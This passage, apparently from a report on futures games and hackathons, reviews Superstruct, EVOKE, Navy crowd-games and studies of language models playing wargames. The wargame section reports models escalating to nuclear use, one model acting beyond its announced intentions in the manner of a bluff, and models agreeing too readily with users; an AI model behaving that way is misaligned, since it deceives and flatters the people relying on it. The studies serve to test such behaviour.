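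Players first described the lives they imagined having in 2019. In Discover's *Forecasting the Future May Be a Matter of Fun and Games* (2008), one of the designers said that a teenage girl should say how a teenage girl would respond. Players then invented "superstructures", new organisations that would bring together people who don't normally cooperate. They also earned badges. Global Dashboard's *The world's first massively multiplayer forecasting game* (2008) describes one for replying quickly to other people's requests and another for thinking about larger systems and longer periods. Neither rewarded accurate forecasts, which nobody could check until 2019.

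In io9's *Join a Mass Experiment in Futurist Speculation with the Game "Superstruct"*, Jamais Cascio, another of the designers, said that most people seemed to be thinking seriously about their lives, though he had expected science-fiction exaggeration and wish-fulfilment. He was struck by a parent who wrote about telling the children that humanity had 23 years left. Other contributions were more theatrical, such as a Superstruct Wiki page, apparently by players, about a military command in San Antonio that runs the American response to the pandemic and faces lawsuits from civil rights groups.

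More than 7,000 people joined the game. The Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT* reports over 1,000 stories and 500 superstructures. The institute studied this material to find "the next major evolutionary phase for human organization", a question that has little to do with pandemics. It included the results in its ten-year forecast for 2009, along with seven strategies for large-scale collaboration.

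Several of the strategies came from problems in running the game. The Institute for the Future's *Superstruct Strategy* (2009) acknowledges that only ten guides were available to award badges to thousands of players. Badges became scarce, so players set up their own group to award them. Other players asked to rebuild the website, and did it in a week once the institute had opened its database to them. Only about one member in a hundred moved to the new site, but the institute judged them its best-functioning group. This suggests recruiting more than one moderator for every 700 players and letting the keenest players do some of the work.

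### EVOKE, 2010

McGonigal designed EVOKE, a teaching game set in 2020. The World Bank launched it on 3 March 2010 as a ten-week course to teach young people, especially in Africa, how to solve social problems (World Bank, 2010). *A Parallel World for the World Bank* (Waddington, 2013) is the best independent account.

Each week, players read a comic about a secret network of problem-solvers and then received three tasks, called Learn, Act and Imagine. For the first comic, in which Tokyo has one month of rice left, players had to blog about a tip for innovators, follow a real innovator on social media, and describe where they would be in 2020 when the network called them to Tokyo. Players who completed the missions could propose a real project, and the best proposals won $1,000, a mentor or an invitation to a conference in Washington.

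The World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections* compares the turnout with the targets:

| | Target | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | 87,500 | 177,673 |
| Registered players | 6,875 | 19,324 |
| Active players | 700 | 4,693 |
| Players who completed the missions | 70 | 223 |
| Projects submitted | 7 | 74 |

Players came from over 150 countries, and the Bank was delighted that the game beat every target. Waddington was less impressed, because the game cost $500,000 and players could finish it by doing one small task a week. About 1 per cent of registered players finished, at a cost of about $2,200 each. The Bank and Waddington are both right about the numbers, but the targets were so low that beating them means little.

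Waddington also thought most of the winning projects were vague and unlikely to succeed. The top prize went to a website for ideas about the future of Buffalo, New York. By the time he wrote, only its abandoned Facebook page and Twitter feed remained.

The World Bank commissioned the Natoma Group to evaluate the game, and reported favourable preliminary results in the second part of *EVOKE Reflections*. In Africa, for example, 21 of 35 respondents (60 per cent) felt a strong effect on their ability to "think big thoughts about the future". The whole survey drew a little over 500 replies, under 3 per cent of registered players, and people who had given up were presumably less likely to answer. The evaluators also interviewed 15 people, four of whom had helped run the game. The Bank mentions no comparison with people who hadn't played.

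In her doctoral thesis *Gaming for Good*, Wichmand (2016) asks how the game helped its winners become social innovators. One player told her it had made them realise "I can't just be a spectator". Interviews like this can show how a game changes someone, but not how often that happens, since the thesis is about winners.

The comics also taught a view of development in which, on Waddington's reading, governments are helpless and entrepreneurs solve crises at a profit. The network will feed Tokyo in return for half the proceeds. When floods bring London close to a cholera epidemic, one of the heroes asks a friend to donate water purifiers because it will be good for his brand. Waddington fears that this view distracts people from deeper reforms such as redistributing wealth. In *The World Bank's First Foray Into Serious Gaming*, Stephen Downes, an education researcher who played the game, was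 also "distressed" by some of its political messages.

The players' proposals don't show what young Africans think their countries need, because people who read every week that enterprise solves crises, and can win start-up money, will naturally propose enterprises. Also, only about 8 per cent of the players, some 1,500 people, were African, and 1,010 of those were in South Africa.

### Did the games foresee the pandemic of 2020?

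Samuel's article makes the boldest claim for these games, describing EVOKE as a simulation in which nearly 20,000 people spent a few weeks living with a respiratory pandemic that began in China in 2020. But a pandemic can hardly have been the game's main subject. Waddington lists the ten weekly topics, including food, power, water, money and cities, and none is a pandemic. The opening voice-over does name pandemics among eight world problems, and the subject may have come up in an episode or a side task. Fewer than 5,000 of those 20,000 people were active players.

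Superstruct did include a detailed pandemic. The table compares the game's version of 2019 with what had happened by the end of 2020. The details come from the game's news video (transcribed on the Superstruct Wiki), krou's list, io9, and the in-game announcement in the Institute for the Future's *Superstruct! Play the game, invent the future* (2008).

| In the scenario | In reality | Score |
|---|---|---|
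| A pandemic of respiratory disease | Covid-19 | Hit |
| Bacteria cause it | A virus caused it | Miss |
| The illness is chronic and incurable | Most people recovered; some had long Covid | Partial |
| Tropical and subtropical cities suffer most | Covid-19 struck hard in every climate | Miss |
| Health insurers collapse or withdraw cover | They mostly carried on | Miss |
| Mercenaries quarantine an ethnic group | No known case | Miss |
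| Russian scientists make a treatment with a do-it-yourself kit and are arrested | Companies and research institutes developed the vaccines | Miss |
| 250 million climate refugees | About 80 million displaced people, for all reasons | Miss |
| The world's food system is close to collapse | Hunger rose, but the system held | Miss |
| An "axis of biofuel" disrupts the energy industry | Nothing similar | Miss |
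| Spam and scams make the internet almost unusable | Scams and false information spread, but the internet worked | Partial |

That is one hit, two partial hits and eight misses. The count is crude because it gives biofuel the same weight as a pandemic, which matters much more, and another judge would divide the list differently. EVOKE adds two misses, since neither its rice shortage in Tokyo nor its brush with cholera in London happened.

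The one correct forecast was also a fairly safe one. SARS had spread from China in 2003, and the World Health Organization had not yet declared the swine flu pandemic over when EVOKE began. According to Samuel, McGonigal writes in *Imaginable* that accurate forecasting takes no great secret, only attention to what experts are warning about. She usually looks about ten years ahead, which explains why a game made in 2010 was set in 2020. Cascio said at the time that "we are not doing prediction, here", which is a fairer description than the later publicity.

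The designers chose the events, but the players predicted the behaviour, and they did much better. McGonigal gives these examples in her interviews:

- Players said they would break quarantine for religious worship, which was the reason they gave most often.
- They would also do so for weddings and parties.
- Some would go to work because they couldn't afford to stay at home.
- Players who practised wearing masks found them uncomfortable and disliked not seeing faces.
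- Mothers asked who would look after the children when schools closed, and whether they would have to stop working.
- A player who knew how doctors had dismissed long-lasting Lyme disease expected them to dismiss the lasting effects of the pandemic too.

All six happened on a large scale, though the designers had partly prompted the last by making the disease chronic. McGonigal admits two big misses, as she can't recall anyone foreseeing that leaders would play down the danger or that many people would carry on as normal. The military command that players imagined in San Antonio was a third miss.

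Six hits to three misses is a good score, but McGonigal picked the hits after the pandemic, when she knew what to look for. She gives no figures for how many players mentioned worship or childcare. A fair count would take a random sample of the stories from 2008 and score every prediction in them. It would also need a comparison with an ordinary questionnaire, which might have found most of the same things for much less money.

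Before the game started, a commenter under krou's post objected that Superstruct players would lose hardly anything by being wrong, whereas people on a prediction market lose money. Researchers have run experiments on role-play as a forecasting method, but the participants played other people rather than themselves. McGonigal believes that a thousand or more players give enough variety to mirror society. More players do bring more variety, but even 20,000 people who enjoy games about the future are an unusual group.

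### Were former players better prepared?

In early 2020, former players wrote to McGonigal that they weren't "freaking out" because they had worked through the panic ten years before. Their accounts are credible, but players who had panicked anyway had little reason to write. McGonigal interviewed 150 players in 2021 and found that they had generally done what they had imagined. They were well under 1 per cent of those who had registered for the two games, and they were recalling entries more than a decade old.

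McGonigal also suggests a reason to be cautious about treating such games as forecasts. In 2007 she worked on World Without Oil, in which about 1,200 people lived through an imaginary oil crisis for 30 days. When oil prices rose the next year, players reported doing things they had imagined in the game. She thinks this may have been priming, meaning that imagining an action made people more likely to take it. If so, the game is useful as training, but the players' later behaviour can't confirm a prediction about everyone else, because the game changed how they behaved.

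McGonigal points to a large body of neuroscience on episodic future thinking. She argues that imagining a disaster can work like exposure therapy, so that people feel recognition instead of shock if it later happens. Even if an imagined event can feel almost real, that is only weak evidence that a game helps people cope with a disaster ten years later.

Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely without providing any evidence that it will happen. McGonigal says it doesn't matter whether an imagined truck is blue or red, because any detail makes the future easier to take seriously. An organiser can check for this effect by asking players how likely the scenario is before and after they write. If their estimates rise although they have learned nothing new, the writing probably caused the rise.

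A proper test of preparedness would need a comparison group. Suppose 2,000 people volunteer for a game about a long power cut. The organisers admit half of them at random and put the rest on a waiting list. After the next real power cut, they ask both groups how they felt, whether they had stored water, and whether they had checked on a neighbour. The results have to include everyone admitted, even those who dropped out. If people dropped out as often as they did in EVOKE, only about 12 of the 1,000 would finish, and those 12 would probably have coped well without the game.

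McGonigal finds that players are "strangely optimistic" after a game, whereas almost all the players in RAND's 1995 exercise on computer attacks came away more worried. The difference may be that McGonigal's players spend their time thinking about how to help. Neither mood indicates how dangerous the future is.

### The US Navy's game about the singularity

The US Navy has used a related format since 2011. LexLeader's *NAWCAD in 2030* explains that the Naval Postgraduate School and the Institute for the Future developed the platform, MMOWGLI (Massive Multiplayer Online War Game Leveraging the Internet). It works more like a suggestion box than a wargame. A player writes an idea of up to 140 characters on a card, and others add cards that build on it, oppose it, redirect it or call for an expert. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, players earn points when others respond to their cards,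 and moderators choose people to work together. The most promising ideas become action plans.

The first game, about piracy off Somalia, had 2,000 registered players and 800 active ones. For a later game about naval aviation, LexLeader reports roughly 6,000 invitations, just over 600 active players, 5,455 cards and 35 action plans. StrategyPage's *Classified MMOGs Go To War* (2013) reports that 650 players in a game on electronic warfare made 5,000 suggestions, which led to 41 plans. Many of the suggestions were duplicates. Duplicates may show that many people see the same problem, but only if the players hadn't already read each other's cards.

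In 2017 the Navy used MMOWGLI for a game on the "singularity", the point when technology produces intelligence greater than a human's. Duffie (2017), in *Crowdsourced Collaboration*, announced a week of play from 27 March and hoped for more than 1,000 players. Diaz (2017), in *Design for Maritime Singularity-MMOWGLI*, quotes Garth Jensen, director for innovation at a division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, who wanted non-technologists to take part too. He said experts thought the singularity could come as soon as 2035. There seems to be no public account of what the players proposed.

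The Navy weakened its question by asking players to help design "our Navy for a 'post-Singularity' world", which assumes that the United States will still have a navy and that people will still design it. A player who expected an AI, or the company that owned it, to command the fleet could have written that on a card, but the Navy could hardly have turned it into an action plan. McGonigal's kind of question would have left open who is in command: "Your ship's AI tells the captain to turn back, and he refuses. You are on the bridge. What do you do?"

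### An AI scenario in McGonigal's steps

Suppose a citizens' group wants to know how much power an AI company could gain over ordinary life. Its members spend a month collecting signals. One finds a council that has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, another a tenant who lets an AI write all her letters to her landlord, and a third an AI model that refuses a legal request because of company policy. The organisers then write this scenario:

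> It is Tuesday 4 March 2036. Your AI assistant pays your bills, orders your medicines and deals with your employer. Nine people in ten use the same company's assistant. At seven in the morning your phone buzzes with new terms for the assistant. From Friday, it will not help with any strike or protest that the government considers a threat to essential services. If you don't accept, your account will close.

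Players write for five minutes about that Tuesday, describing what they feel, what they do before Friday, and what they need but can't get. A nurse who had planned to strike might accept the terms because the assistant orders her father's insulin. A shopkeeper might refuse, then realise that his suppliers deal only with assistants. A teenager might lend her account to neighbours who refused. A griefer could offer to sell anonymous accounts and then report everyone who buys one. On the fourth day, the organisers announce that 96 per cent of users have accepted, and ask who has changed their mind.

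The organisers should sort the entries by whether people approved and by what stopped them from refusing. If most of those who object accept anyway, usually to get medicines or wages, the company's power rests on those two services. The group could start campaigning now for pharmacies and employers to keep a way of dealing with people who have no assistant, and for a right to move one's records to a competitor.

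A game for elites would probably miss how the public would respond. In Intelligence Rising, public discontent is part of a single stability score. In a tabletop exercise, a minister may announce an emergency measure and the players move on. But a company or government that controls advanced AI needs millions of people to go along with it, and only those people know what they would put up with, what they couldn't do without and how they would get round the rules. A dozen officials are unlikely to think, for example, of a teenager lending out her account.

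People may also exaggerate their courage, since refusing the terms in a game has no real consequences. The organisers can ask each player what they did the last time an app they relied on changed its terms. They should also recruit people who would never sign up for an online game, perhaps through libraries and by telephone, because they may depend on an assistant in different ways. The game can't show what the company and the government agreed in private. A game with opposing teams would suit that subject better.

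The sponsor also matters, because AI executives rehearsing for a public revolt could learn from such a game what would make people angry, but equally how much they can impose before anyone resists. The organisers should therefore publish the results, so that the players and their representatives learn as much from them as the company does.

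## Using a hackathon to produce and test ideas about the future

A public futures game produces thousands of stories, which somebody then has to turn into a plan. In a hackathon, the participants do that work themselves. They produce a forecast, a draft policy, a computer model, a prototype or a new game that other people can examine and criticize.

In autumn 2025, one hackathon team fitted statistical models to a public database of AI incidents and forecast that incidents would increase six- to elevenfold within five years. That implies growth of 43 to 62 per cent a year, which anyone can compare with the database each year until 2030. This makes the forecast much easier to check than a minister's decision in a tabletop exercise. Readers can also see the forecast's main weakness, which is that the database grows when people report more incidents, even if no more of them happen.

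### Planning the weekend

After its tabletop exercise, the government that suspected an AI company of secretly being a year ahead might want a tool for detecting such a lead. A foundation could hold a hackathon to build one.

The brief should state who will use the result and what they have to work with. "Build something that detects AI leads" would probably lead most teams to build dashboards. A better brief would be "A regulator with four analysts and no right to enter data centres wants to know within a month if one company has pulled a year ahead. What should the analysts measure, and how often would they raise a false alarm?" This rules out ideas that depend on secret data. Writing such a brief takes time, so it helps to start well before the event. BlueDot Impact's *London* (2025), an invitation to a weekend on the economics of advanced AI, describes a separate phase beforehand for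 working out the research questions.

An open call mostly attracts people who like hackathons, so the foundation would also have to invite people who know about electricity grids, the chip trade and how AI companies keep projects quiet, and introduce them to programmers before the weekend. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 100,356 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that the average team has three people and works for about 36 hours. If each person works for 25 of those hours, the team has 75 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. That is enough to analyse a data set that the organisers have already cleaned, but not to find one and negotiate access to it.

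Mentors are most useful on the first evening, when a team can still change its question without losing much work. For example, a mentor who used to work at an AI company could ask, "What would the company do if it knew you were watching its electricity meter?"

Organisers should announce the judging criteria at the start, because teams will build whatever the judges reward. Here, the judges could assess how well each team has estimated the rate of false alarms, whether a stranger could repeat the analysis, and whether the team has explained how to defeat its own method.

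The organisers also need to decide beforehand who will receive the results and pay for further work. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) warns that most participants may not want to continue, so some of the money should be spent on finding someone else who does. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, invites promising teams into a longer programme called Studio, and then into a fellowship that aims at published papers. Its 45 hackathons have had more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 reports. Even with four people to a team, fewer than 2,000 participants would have contributed to a report, so organisers should expect many people to leave without finishing one.

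### Three hackathons on AI and power

Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, held the AI Forecasting Hackathon from 31 October to 2 November 2025. *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon*, the invitation to the local hub at the Swiss university EPFL, lists forecasting models, scenario analyses, policy briefs and empirical studies among the possible entries. People also took part in Toronto, where Trajectory Labs' *Hackathon* records 24 attending, and in Dubai, where AI Safety UAE's *AI Foresight Hackathon* (2025) limited teams to four people. Newcomers needed only curiosity, according to AISIG's *AI Forecasting & Timeline Models Hackathon*. The organisers received more than 35 entries, and a forecast of AI incidents won.

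The brief named *AI 2027*, written by the AI Futures Project, as an inspiration, and the project's Eli Lifland gave the opening talk. This was a good way to teach beginners how to build a forecast. But if most entries had predicted very fast progress, that would have been poor evidence that progress will be fast, because all the teams had just heard the same forecaster.

The Technical AI Governance Challenge ran from 30 January to 1 February 2026. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* advertised more than 500 participants worldwide, who would build tools for enforcing international agreements on AI. Another invitation with the same title was addressed to engineers, researchers and developers, and required no experience of governance. The organisers promised to evaluate every project but couldn't guarantee everyone written feedback, which is a pity because a team that learns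 only its rank doesn't know what to fix.

The brief for this event stated that international verification mechanisms "exist and work" and that only practical tools for using them at scale were missing. A few months earlier, the AI Futures Project had concluded that much of the technology to verify a pause didn't exist. A participant might also have thought that the real obstacle was governments refusing inspections, which would be hard to argue by building software.

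The Human Rights Foundation reversed the usual roles at a hackathon in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 by making eight human rights defenders the team captains. Software developers helped them build tools for activists living under authoritarian governments, according to the foundation's *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026). People who have been followed or censored are more likely to choose problems that activists actually face. But these captains were famous dissidents, and an unknown activist without foreign contacts may need different tools.

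### The Oxford design sprint

A short event can also produce something lasting without a contest. In 2019, a five-day design sprint at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave Intelligence Rising its fixed teams and rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name five participants: Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had been developing the free-form role-play, and Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg.

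The designers left with a playable but unfinished game. After trying it out, they held a second sprint in February 2020. The pandemic then forced them to build an online version, which they began testing that April and continued to develop for another year and a half. Specialists in game design and risk communication joined along the way. The designers led 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, 22 of which were paid for by clients.

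This group had several advantages that most hackathon teams lack. Its members had seen how the old game failed, so they knew what to fix. The people who would run the new game helped design it, and paying clients later gave them a reason to maintain it. We can't tell from one case which of these advantages mattered most, but choices made in a few days can last for years, as the division into two governments and two companies did.

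### What happens to the projects afterwards

Most hackathon projects end within days. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) followed 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in April and May 2018, mostly at universities. More than half of the teams had written that they intended to continue. Six months later, the researchers checked GitHub for changes to each project's code and found that 35 per cent of the projects had at least one change after the event, 17 per cent were still active by the sixth day, and 3.6 per cent (21 projects) were active after five months.

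McIntosh and Hardin studied 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019 and found that 7 per cent showed activity after six months, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021).

Prizes seem to do little to keep hackathon projects going. Nolte and colleagues found that teams that won one of only a few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working for the next few days, but not for the next few months. Projects lasted longer if the team had varied skills, knew the technologies it was using, and planned to find users or funding. The paper reports that projects by teams with diverse skills were 71 per cent less likely to end, but this compares a diversity score of 0 with a score of 1, and no team scored above 0.8. For a more typical difference between teams, the same model gives a reduction of about 20 per cent.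 Diversity may not have caused even that reduction, since the researchers only observed the teams.

*The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021), a study of 22,183 hackathon projects, found that other projects reused about a third of the pieces of code that teams created during the events. A project can also continue under a new team. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) describes five teams at a Microsoft hackathon, where 70 per cent of the participants wanted to continue. Two of the five projects were going to continue, but without any of their original members.

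Changes to code are a poor measure of what happens to ideas about the future, because a forecast may be complete when the hackathon ends, and a ministry can adopt a policy draft without telling the people who wrote it. After six months, organisers should ask whether anyone has used, tested or rejected each proposal, and why. If good work is unfinished, they can hold what Technical.ly (2013) calls a "finishathon", a follow-up event where teams complete their projects and look for someone to take them on.

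### How far judges agree

Whether the best entry wins depends on the judges, who often disagree. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had 27 experts score 307 product ideas generated by language models. On several criteria, the experts' exact scores agreed no better than chance. They agreed more on which ideas belonged in the better half, but some of the overlaps were hardly larger than chance would produce. If two judges each pick half of the ideas at random, about a third of the ideas picked by either will be on both lists.

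Experience with hackathons doesn't guarantee that judges will agree. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) reports ratings of 30 projects by two people who had organised and judged hackathons and by several language models. Agreement among all the raters was weaker on novelty than on usefulness, which is a problem for hackathons meant to produce new ideas. In *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection Process*, eight judges of a medical research award also agreed poorly overall, but they agreed best on the quality of the methods. Judges of AI forecasts may likewise agree more when asked "Could someone repeat this analysis?" than when asked "How important is this?"

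Disagreement among judges can be useful. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, analysed 67 start-up competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 companies. Among companies with the same average score, those that divided the judges later raised more money and earned more revenue, and were no more likely to fail. He argues that an idea everyone likes gives a company no advantage because competitors will copy it. This reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts, since being unpopular doesn't make a forecast more accurate. But a panel that looks for consensus could easily discard an unusual scenario that one judge had good reasons to take seriously. Organisers could let each judge send one entry to the final even if the others object.

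Asking judges to compare entries is another way to deal with some judges being stricter than others. Athalye describes how HackMIT, a student hackathon, sent 100 judges round the projects for 90 minutes. Each judge decided only whether a project was better or worse than the last one they had seen, and a computer combined the answers into a ranking. A panel of five then heard five-minute pitches from the top ten. This works for demonstrations, but policy papers take longer to judge. If three judges each spend 20 minutes on each of 35 reports, they spend 35 hours in total.

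Organisers can also judge forecasts after the outcomes are known. In the student contests run by OPTIC, teams spend a few hours giving probabilities for about 30 questions, and the organisers name the winners months later. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) reports $30,000 in prizes for the makers of 19 forecasting programs, and the overall winner published his code. Waiting isn't practical for a forecast about 2035, but a hackathon could ask every team for five predictions about the next six months and hold back half of the prize until those six months have passed.

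### Making the proposals face an opponent

Hackathons encourage people to finish something, even when they have misunderstood the problem. Harvard Magazine's *College Hackathons* (2017) describes teams that, as the deadline approaches, make a demonstration show the desired result even though the project doesn't work. It also criticizes many projects for addressing the participants' own immediate concerns rather than the causes of social problems. AI has made convincing demonstrations even easier to produce, since it can now write most of a team's software. Judges can respond by testing each prototype on data that the team hasn't seen.

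The sponsor's choice of theme is harder to correct. The *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* offered $10,000 in prizes and a trip to London, and its invitation said that "the most powerful solution to technological risk is often more technology". Someone who favoured a law, or not building the technology at all, had little reason to enter. Organisers could reserve a prize for the best argument that the brief is wrong, and have people with no ties to the sponsor choose the winner.

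Organisers don't seem to have published an account of a hackathon followed by a game in which opponents attack its proposals, though the two would work well together. Suppose the winning team proposes detecting a secret lead in AI by monitoring data centres' electricity use. Two weeks later, the foundation holds a four-hour game in which some people play the regulator and others the AI company. The company's players read the proposal two days in advance so they can look for ways round it.

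They might rent computing power abroad through five subsidiaries, or sell spare capacity to customers so that the company's electricity use never jumps. They might also tell the minister that the meters reveal trade secrets and threaten to move the company to another country. The regulator's players have to respond with the staff and legal powers in their brief. The winning team watches, then has a week to revise its proposal before the judges award the second half of the prize.

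The game would test whether people could evade or block the scheme, but not whether a meter can distinguish training a new model from ordinary use. Engineers would have to test that with measurements from a real data centre. The foundation should publish the revised proposal together with the attacks, including those the team couldn't answer, so that a government considering the scheme knows what it would still have to solve.

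## Using language models as players and adjudicators

A game in which an AI company attacks a regulator's metering scheme would take about a dozen people an afternoon and produce one result. Language models could play the same game a hundred times overnight. The organisers could then see which ways of evading the meters recur, and give the most troublesome ones to the human players.

The main attraction of using language models is that a game can be run many more times. League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most games described as analytic have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support statistical conclusions. Models can also stand in for people who don't attend. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready* describes an imagined Pentagon game in which four-star generals are invited but substitutes come instead. One person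 can also play alone, with models as every other party, which appeals to teachers. The US Army War College wants its students to practise planning campaigns repeatedly, according to its journal War Room (2026), and its earlier games with strict rules and laborious adjudication had mixed results.

### Setting up a game for one person

Suppose an official at the regulator wants to test the metering scheme by herself one evening. A simple program can run the game if she prepares five things:

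1. **A role prompt.** This tells the model whom it represents, what that party wants, what it knows and what limits it faces. For example: "You run an AI company that is secretly a year ahead. You have read the regulator's plan. You want to keep your lead secret without losing your licence."
2. **The state of the world.** A page of facts lists things like the company's electricity use, its cash and the minister's patience. Some facts are secret from one side. The program supplies the current page at the start of every turn, so that nobody relies on the model to remember it.
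3. **A way to move.** A list of permitted moves makes the runs easy to count and compare. Free text lets the company do something nobody listed, such as bribing the firm that installs the meters, but somebody then has to sort the answers into categories.
4. **An adjudicator.** A model in a separate conversation reads both sides' moves, decides what follows and updates the page of facts.
5. **A log.** The program saves every prompt, move, ruling and die roll, along with the exact version of each model.

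To run the game a hundred times, the official replaces herself with another model. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a system for games of this kind in which AI, humans or both can handle each stage. She could therefore keep the adjudication and leave the playing to models.

Language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a persuasive official who plays alone may win because the adjudicator agrees with her too readily. She can reduce this risk by having the program rewrite both sides' moves in the same plain style and label them A and B, so that the adjudicator can't tell which side is human.

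### Models as national leaders

Most of the experiments have been about war, partly because armies were already considering language models as advisers. In early 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of invented countries: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five escalated, the base version worst. Few officials would use a base model, so its behaviour mainly shows how much the later training matters.

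*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which separately played the same crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models behaved broadly alike, but the models could be more aggressive, and the models' choices shifted with changes to the scenario. Newer models have long since replaced all those tested in both studies, so the results are now mostly useful as a guide to what researchers should test.

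Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much more capable models for *AI Arms and Influence*: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have also had successors since. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers, so they had to work out which were more extreme.

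A model first had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and picked an action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
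|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of the 14 times each model played a side, so 7 per cent is a single case. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme.

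In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, though a losing model sometimes reduced its violence. Separating announcements from actions also let Payne measure bluffing. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once the crisis became more violent, it usually went further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most from game to game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

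League and Dawson expected similar violence in their game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, the model players set their own aims and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

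They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' character, cause escalation. They admit that a few runs of three versions can't settle this, especially as their players wrote moves freely while Payne's chose from a list. Payne's results suggest that both causes matter. GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in different scenarios, and Claude never reached all-out war in a tournament where both of its rivals did.

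League and Dawson also write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. No single model used tactical nuclear weapons that often, so the figure must be the share of games in which at least one side used them.

A larger experiment could separate the explanations. The organisers would run the border crisis in four versions, with or without an assigned objective and with either a list of moves or free text. Thirty runs of each version with each of three models would come to 360 games. With twelve people per game, the same experiment would need 4,320 players, so it is practical only with models.

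In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming, which they regard as a method for studying human thinking. They accept that such games help researchers understand the models. This seems right, and an army that plans to ask a model for advice has good reason to find out how the model behaves when it is losing.

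### Games with people and models together

Two exercises put people and models in the same game. The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation ran the first in April 2025 with In-Q-Tel, the non-profit that built Snow Globe and invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that six people worked out a response to a crisis between countries with invented names. Each chose an AI assistant with a character, such as the Pacifist, the Aggressor or the Tactician. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded.

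The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters of them said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. There were six players, but the figures imply that almost certainly only four answered the survey, so "three-quarters" means three people. Still, the assistants' new suggestions are the most interesting result, because Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, and a model may be able to supply a few of them.

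Everyone who answered also agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". But only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources. The rest had little basis for judging its accuracy.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve countries played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The human players had thirty minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. The model received the same information and had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before choosing a single national response.

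When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest to the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude oil exports, staged footage of the boarding and deniable underwater operations. The players split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Organisers want this from an opponent, and the players recognised many of the model's moves as typical Russian behaviour.

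Four Russia specialists who hadn't played reviewed the model's moves and found them too reasonable. The model never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate gesture, and it never tried to intimidate another leader in private. Its Russia also suffered no corruption, breakdowns or muddled orders. Wolfe attributes some of this to the prompt, which penalised moves that might provoke NATO, displease China or cause unrest at home. The prompt also gave President Putin's government the greatest weight without describing how he behaves.

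Payne's models were remarkably willing to use nuclear weapons, while Wolfe's was calmer than the Russian government. The models differed, but so did their instructions, and an organiser can probably make an opponent bolder or milder by changing a few sentences in them. This is convenient for training, but it also means that an opponent's restraint in such a game is not evidence that the real country would show restraint.

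The reviewers could say whether the moves looked like ones Russia would make, but not whether a human team would have done better. To find out, the institute could have had specialists play Russia in a second game and given reviewers both records without saying which was which.

### When a model's game might inform policy

Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin argued in September 2026 that no game of this kind should inform policy without an auditable safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The experiments suggest several failures that it would have to rule out.

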